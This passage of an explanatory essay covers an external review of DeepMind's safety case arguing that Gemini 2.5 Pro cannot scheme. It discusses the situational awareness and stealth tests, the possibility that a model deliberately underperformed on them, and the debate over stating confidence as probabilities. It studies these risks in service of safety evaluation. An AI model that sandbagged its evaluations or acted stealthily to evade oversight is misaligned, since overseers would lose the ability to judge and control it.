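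Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They found DeepMind's statements of confidence inconsistent. DeepMind's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm, but the top claim in its argument diagram is an unqualified "could not". DeepMind also did not define severe harm, so for their own analysis the reviewers took it to mean losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

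DeepMind tested situational awareness with eleven tasks. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that the eleven tasks amounted to about three distinct ones.

The number of independent tests can make a large difference. Suppose a model without situational awareness always fails tests for it, and a model with situational awareness fails each one 30% of the time. Failing eleven independent tests would divide the odds that a model has situational awareness by more than 500,000, while failing three would divide them by 37.

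The reviewers considered only two of the five stealth tests to be meaningful support for DeepMind's claim, and two others to be weak evidence against it. The stealth and situational awareness tests also both rely on the assumption that the model did not deliberately underperform, since a model that did would seem to lack both abilities. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument for ruling it out.

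They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. This objection concerns a premise of the argument, so better test results would not resolve it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in the form that matters in real use. These categories are likelihood ratios expressed in words, describing how much better the evidence fits a claim than its opposite. The reviewers gave no figures in the main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests represented real use.

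They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and considered its gaps typical of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

### The dispute over numbers

People who write safety cases are mostly sceptical of expressing confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed methods for quantifying confidence can give implausible results and that their proponents seldom test them in experiments or against historical cases.

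The objection is strongest for events without precedent. In the cyber case, nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the argument relies on monitoring to detect them after release. But monitoring may miss them. To assess that risk, experts would have to estimate how likely and how harmful the unknown attacks are, which monitoring was meant to make unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases, meaning the ability to limit the damage from an unforeseen attack.

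Supporters of numerical probabilities can reply that a decision to release a model implies one anyway. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer who releases the model to minimise expected harm must believe that the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.1%. A developer who writes only "low" still depends on that belief, but readers cannot examine it. The proposals by Levy and Perl and by Kaur would make such numbers explicit. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that anyone claiming a probability of harm should argue for it within the safety case, instead of adding a confidence figure to the finished argument.

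A range of probabilities is a compromise between giving a single number and giving none. An assessor might say that the evidence supports any probability of catastrophe between 0.01% and 2%. With the 0.1% threshold, release is better at the bottom of this range and delay is better at the top. The assessor cannot rank the two options on this evidence, so their preferences are incomplete. A cautious regulator can choose between them by acting on the highest probability in the range. Conservative Bayesian inference and the sum of doubts follow the same principle, since both give the worst result consistent with the stated beliefs.

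A probability range shows how weak the evidence is, which a single figure such as 0.5% would hide. But an assessor has to justify both endpoints, and a very wide range combined with a cautious decision rule will block every release. Developers would then have a reason to argue for a narrower range than the evidence supports.

Current rules mostly let developers choose how to state their confidence. Levy and Perl found that the EU AI Act sets no number for acceptable risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it accepts words such as "unlikely" as well as figures. Car and aircraft safety standards, by contrast, specify how rigorous the safety work must be for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues know of no such standard for the most advanced AI models. They also know of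 no agreed guidelines on how developers of these models should assess confidence, and they recommend writing some.
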